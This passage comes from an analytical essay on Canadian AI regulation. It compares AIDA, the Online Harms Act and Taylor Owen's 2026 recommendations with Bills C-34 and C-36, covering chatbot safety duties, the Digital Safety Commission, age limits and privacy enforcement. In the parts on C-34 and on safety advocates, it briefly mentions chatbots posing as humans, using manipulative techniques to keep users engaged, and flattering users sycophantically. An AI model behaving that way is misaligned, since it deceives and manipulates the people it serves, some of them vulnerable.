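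The consultation plainly changed the design of the Online Harms Act, which cannot be said of the process that produced AIDA. However, Owen helped create that design and is not a detached judge of it. The consultation also took so long that the government introduced the bill only ten months before the prorogation that killed it. Like AIDA, the Act had a bundling problem, because the same bill also changed the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act.

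### The investment scam videos

On *Uncommons*, Owen gave the example of AI-made videos that promoted investment scams during the 2025 election. Suppose a fake party leader recommends a trading site in one such video, a social network's algorithm shows the video to thousands of people, and some of them lose their savings.

The Online Harms Act, as introduced, would not have covered the scam video, because fraud was not one of its seven types of harmful content. Owen's argument therefore depends on extending the Act, and Owen (2026) later recommended adding fraud and scam content in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*. With that change, the network would have to assess how its ranking and advertising systems expose people to scams, then reduce the risk. It might check the identity of advertisers who sell investments, or limit the reach of new accounts that use a politician's face.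 It would also have to let users flag the video, report in its safety plan how much scam content it had found, and open its data to accredited researchers. The 24-hour deadline would not apply unless Parliament extended that too. If the fraudster moved the conversation to private messages, the Act would still not cover those messages.

The AIDA fraud offence that Tech Newsday mentions concerned a person who made an AI system available. A fraudster who used someone else's tool to make and post a video would probably have escaped this clause, because he made only the video available, but he would still have faced ordinary fraud law. The clause would not have covered the toolmaker either, who would have lacked the intent to defraud. The November 2023 amendments would have added duties for general-purpose systems, which might have applied to some video generators, but they would not have required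 the network to take the video down.

The amendments could still have covered the network through its ranking system. If that system was high-impact, the network had to reduce the risk of "harm", which AIDA defined to include an individual's economic loss. As written, then, the amended AIDA came closer to covering Owen's example of scam videos than did the Online Harms Act, which he had praised. But it lacked the features that make his approach attractive: a regulator outside the industry department, complaints from the public and access to data for researchers. The example supports a duty on platforms to deal with fraud, but it does not show that Bill C-63 already had one.

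### A different order, or a different aim?

In 2023 the Centre had asked for a broader AI law, and Owen was now giving priority to other statutes. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the Centre's recommendations were conditional on AIDA going ahead and Owen did not rule out an AI law. He wrote in his 2026 report that effective governance could "at least initially" come from targeted measures, which might later "fall short and demand stand-alone AI regulation". Starting with those measures would build the government's expertise and leave time to consult on what should follow.

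The order still matters a great deal to the people whose concerns would be addressed second. A social media law applies to services whose main purpose is communication between users, and many of the decisions that worried AIDA's critics are made outside those services.

| AI harm | Online Harms Act as introduced | AIDA with the November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake on a large social network | Blocked within 24 hours of a flag | General duty on the network to reduce risk |
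| Hiring tool that ranks women lower | Not covered | Duties on the vendor and the employer |
| Lender's model that treats an ethnic group unfairly | Not covered | Duties on the lender |
| Police use of a biased face recognition tool | Not covered | Duties on the vendor, none on the police |

Privacy law, the other half of Owen's later plan, could help with hiring and credit by giving people rights over automated decisions. Other laws apply too. According to openparliament.ca, Scassa warned against assuming that Canada has no AI regulation because AIDA failed. She said privacy commissioners, human rights commissions and financial regulators all deal with AI in some form. But she added that many of the existing measures are voluntary and lack oversight, and that reform will be piecemeal unless the government maps out the changes needed.

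The weakness in putting platforms first is that Owen set no date or test for moving beyond them. He had a good reason to start there, since a law is workable when it addresses a known harm and an identifiable company. Government use is the hardest case, because neither AIDA nor the Online Harms Act would have bound a federal department that used AI to make decisions about people. The Centre had asked for a separate law on such use in 2023, and even a successful platform law would not bring that law any closer.

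## What Owen proposed instead, and what the government did in 2026

Taylor Owen set out his alternative to AIDA in a report to the federal AI Strategy Task Force. The government had asked him to advise on "Safe AI & Public Trust", and the Centre published the report on 22 January 2026. Helen Hayes collaborated on it, but Owen presented its conclusions as his own opinion, so it is better evidence of his view of a general AI law than anything the Centre filed on the bill.

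The task force had about thirty members and worked quickly. At a hearing on 12 February 2026, a member of Parliament put the number at 28 and described a 30-day "national sprint" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence*, 2026). Critics had complained in the press that the group leaned too far towards industry, and Owen largely agreed. By his count, four of thirty members focused on safety. He told the committee that few members were experts on governance or privacy, or came from civil society groups campaigning on those issues, and that he would probably have designed the process differently. He still called it a form of meaningful consultation, though insufficient.

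### Two old bills before a new one

Citing other countries' experience, Owen argued that AI governance "does not necessarily require generalized AI legislation", giving AIDA as his example of such legislation. He recommended that the government revive and amend two lapsed proposals, the Online Harms Act and the CPPA, and extend the first to AI platforms. He left open the possibility of a stand-alone AI law later if these fell short.

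Owen took several of his models from the European Union's AI Act, including the labelling of AI content and human oversight of high-risk systems. But the Act is a general AI law, so it isn't evidence that a country can do without one. California's Senate Bill 243, which he also cited, is a better precedent for the targeted approach because it deals only with conversational AI. Among other things, it requires a protocol to prevent chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content.

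### How the plan meets the objections to AIDA

Much of Owen's plan would answer the Centre's criticisms of 2022 and 2023, though he did not present it as a reply. AIDA's commissioner would have worked inside ISED, under the minister who promoted the industry. Owen proposed an independent Digital Safety Commission, modelled on the one in Bill C-63, that could demand data from companies, audit their algorithms, and issue orders, penalties and corrective action plans. He called independent authority "a democratic necessity" because global technology firms have much more information and technical capacity than governments.

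He also suggested that the Commission do the audits itself, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms hire independent auditors. Under AIDA, a company under suspicion could have chosen and paid its own auditor. AIDA also had no way to receive complaints from the public, which under Owen's proposal would go to an AI and digital safety ombudsperson within the Commission.

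Owen's answer to the objection about framework laws is less complete. AIDA left cabinet to define "high-impact" systems, whereas his amended Online Harms Act would explicitly cover social media and consumer-facing AI and require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks before and after they release a product. A chatbot company would know far more about its obligations than it would have under AIDA. For the protection of children, however, Owen pointed to section 65 of Bill C-63, which requires operators to build in whatever design features the regulations provide. He did name some safeguards, including child-impact assessments, high-privacy settings by default and crisis protocols for chatbots.

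On consultation, Owen proposed standing citizens' assemblies or panels with demographically representative members, and advisory councils that would meet regularly, for example with young people and Indigenous stakeholders. He cited Taiwan's assemblies on AI and the Centre's own youth assembly. A standing body would make it harder for a minister to draft a bill first and consult afterwards, as happened with AIDA. But Owen listed these bodies under "other measures", outside both of the statutes he wanted to revive, and said the government "could" adopt them, which makes them easier to drop than the rest of the plan.

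### What he would keep from the privacy act

Owen picked out three sections of the CPPA that would give people some control over their data and over automated decisions about them.

| CPPA section | What an organization would have to do | What Owen would add |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Publish its data policies and an account of how it uses automated systems for decisions with a significant impact | Broader public reporting |
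| 63 | Explain such a decision to the person it affects | Mandatory human review of consequential automated decisions |
| 72 | Transfer a person's data, on request, to another organization that the person chooses | Common technical standards, and coverage of the person's network of online contacts |

He also wanted the revived act to include a right to have data deleted, and rules for labelling AI-made content and recording its origin.

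Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. The bank would already have published a general account of how it uses such models. She could ask for an explanation of the refusal, and under Owen's addition an employee would have to review it. If cabinet had included lending, AIDA would have made the bank check the model for bias before she applied. That check matters because a single explanation will seldom reveal that a model treats one ethnic group worse than others. Owen's duty to assess systemic risk could catch such a pattern, but he placed that duty in the online harms law, which would govern social media and consumer AI products, not a bank's credit model.

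### Testimony to the Science and Research committee

In February, Owen repeated to the committee that "Canada does not need sweeping new AI legislation." He said that both older bills had cross-partisan support and that Parliament could revive them quickly. This was optimistic for the privacy act, given the earlier dispute over its tribunal.

A committee member asked whether Canada had an independent authority over AI. Owen said it did not, and described two ways to create one. The first was a single body that regulates many kinds of AI according to risk, as in the European Union. He attributed this model to the earlier privacy bill, but the features he described were those of AIDA, its companion in Bill C-27. The second was to have separate regulators oversee AI in their own fields. An online harms law would cover consumer products, and existing authorities would cover health care and finance.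 He expected Canada and many other countries to choose the second.

When asked about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Owen told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that he knew of no mechanism designed for it and that the legal means of emergency intervention were outside his expertise. He thought such risks needed different treatment from those of consumer products. AIDA would have given the minister the power to stop a dangerous system, but Owen's plan has no equivalent for systems outside the products his Commission would supervise.

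### Bills C-34 and C-36

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would enact two statutes, one containing duties for social media and AI chatbot services and the other creating the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. The bill targets the same seven types of harmful content as the Online Harms Act, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. A chatbot company would have to:

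- reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content;
- take emergency measures when a user is in crisis;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot behaves harmfully;
- build in design features that protect children;
- publish a digital safety plan that reports how it has met these duties.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* gives more detail on the second and third duties. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediate support that provides human contact. Harmful behaviour includes posing as a human, giving advice while posing as a licensed professional, and using manipulative techniques to keep a user engaged.

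The Commission would audit companies, order them to comply and penalize those that did not. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum fine for an offence at $20 million or 5%. The Online Harms Act would have allowed administrative penalties of up to 6%. Osler describes the new act as one of the first in Canada to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

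Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled Bill C-36 five days later. It would replace the private-sector privacy law with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The new act would protect children's data, give people rights concerning automated decisions and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Chatbot companies that handle personal information would have to follow the privacy rules like any other business, though Bill C-36 has no chapter on chatbots comparable to the one in C-34. The Digital Safety Commission would take over enforcement of the privacy rules from the Privacy Commissioner.

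Neither bill is in force. The House debated C-34 in October 2026 and sent it to its heritage committee, which began hearings in November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to the MediaPolicy.ca blog post *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Government open to amending digital safety bill* that Marc Miller, the culture minister, is open to "reasonable" amendments. The governing Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which ones pass. Bill C-36 is further from taking effect. In July, Parliament Audit expected its rules to apply only from about 2030.

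### How the bills compare with Owen's report

| Owen's recommendation | Bills C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|
| Bring AI platforms under online harms law | C-34 covers AI chatbot services |
| A Digital Safety Commission with audits, orders and penalties | C-34 creates one with these powers |
| Crisis protocols for chatbots | C-34 requires emergency measures |
| Labels on AI-made content, through privacy law | C-34 requires them of social media services |
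| Fraud and scams as a category of harmful content | Not among the seven types in C-34 |
| Rights over automated decisions | C-36 includes such rights |
| A Digital Safety Commission that shares data with the Privacy Commissioner | C-36 gives the Commission the enforcement of privacy law |

The overlap is large, but it does not show that the government took its design from Owen. Most of what the two have in common was already in Bill C-63. The government also cites years of consultation with victims, industry and others, and a group of online safety experts that it reconvened from March to May 2026. Owen sat in that group in 2022, so any influence he had did not begin with the task force.

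The bill also leaves out some of what he wanted. The government describes a complaints service for users dissatisfied with how a social media company handled child sexual abuse content or non-consensual intimate images. The ombudsperson Owen proposed would have taken complaints about AI as well. The government cites past citizens' assemblies as background to C-34 but does not describe a standing one.

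Owen discussed C-34 on CBC's *Front Burner* the day after it appeared. According to McGill's *Taylor Owen on the Safe Social Media Act and AI Chatbots* (2026), he welcomed an independent regulator with audit powers and substantial fines, but thought its design still needed work to ensure enough technical capacity. He also defended the bill's most disputed feature, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The Commission could exempt a service with sufficient safeguards for children, and Owen saw this as a deliberate choice against a permanent ban, because "a ban assumes that these products can never be made safe".

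### Fifty decisions left for later

Michael Geist, who had wanted the government to start over on AIDA, was more positive about C-34. In testimony on 1 December, he supported the duty to act responsibly and the design duty to protect children (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). But he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. These include which platforms the act covers, what design features those platforms must build and what they must do about harmful content.

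People made the same complaint about AIDA, but this time most of the open questions would go to a regulator outside the ministries. That should reassure anyone who feared a minister's discretion, though a company trying to learn its obligations today is no better off. One member of Parliament argued that settling everything in the statute would take a 1,500-page bill, a claim that Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, calls implausible. Even if it were true, Parliament could still settle a few of the largest questions, such as which services the act covers, in a page or two.

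The gaps are a particular problem for the age limit. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, told the House that by the government's estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. The government plans to bring the age limit into force first, so platforms would have to check users' ages before anyone could grant an exemption. Geist objects that the bill contains no criteria for exemptions, and that age checks would expose adults as well as children to privacy risks. He would drop the ban, write safety standards into the act and restrict young people's access to a platform only if it fails to meet those standards.

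According to MediaPolicy.ca, Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested a smaller change, which was to delay the age limit until the Commission can review safety plans. Owen's defence of the limit depends on some such change, because a restriction is conditional only if someone can judge whether a company has met the condition.

Conservative members also raised concerns about censorship. C-34 would not require companies to remove hate speech, but it would make them address it in their safety plans, and many expect those plans to stop algorithms from promoting it. Owen, who also testified, asked the Conservatives, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" That is a fair question about ranking, but it does not address the critics' other fear, that companies facing large fines will delete lawful posts to be safe.

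### Who should enforce privacy law

Geist also objects to moving privacy enforcement to the new Commission, as does the digital rights group OpenMedia in a public campaign. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomes the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and its stronger rules on consent and deletion. But it objects that a single member of a cabinet-appointed Commission would enforce them, and that the Commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment.

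Tessono and colleagues had made nearly the same argument against AIDA's commissioner in 2022. The new arrangement is better than AIDA's, because the Commission would be a separate body with its own statute. But C-36 reduces the independence of privacy oversight compared with the present system, in which the Privacy Commissioner answers to Parliament. It also departs from Owen's report, which asked that the Digital Safety Commission, the Privacy Commissioner and the Competition Bureau be able to share data and work together. A merger would let one regulator deal with a chatbot that both misuses personal data and harms a child, but the power to share data would bring much of that benefit while keeping privacy under an officer of Parliament.

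OpenMedia did not oppose C-34 outright. Schuler reported in November, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, that the group had asked the heritage committee to strengthen the Commission's independence, build rights protections into safety plans and rethink the age checks.

### Too little regulation or too much

Some safety advocates regard C-34 as a beginning, including two whose views Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on details still to come. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The bill's rule against manipulative engagement might cover some of this, but a chatbot can be sycophantic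 even if nobody designed it to manipulate.

Others put speed first, including a pediatrician who urged members of Parliament to pass the bill quickly, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Owen's position is compatible with both views, because he wanted basic protections soon and allowed for a broader AI law later. But his reservation gives advocates like Tessari L'Allié little basis for holding the government to a broader law, and C-34 directly regulates only one kind of AI product.

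The C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank on economic policy, has warned against excessive precaution. Owen generally answers such objections by arguing that rules help adoption. He told the Science and Research committee that only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI systems while 88% wanted stronger governance, and that people would not adopt AI as the government hoped until the government closed this gap. The polls show that Canadians want rules, but not that they would use AI more once the rules existed, and Owen himself wrote that adoption was already moving at a historically unprecedented rate. The harms he documents, such as chatbots that respond badly to people in a mental health crisis, are a stronger argument for rules. They justify the emergency duties in C-34 whether or not those duties increase adoption.
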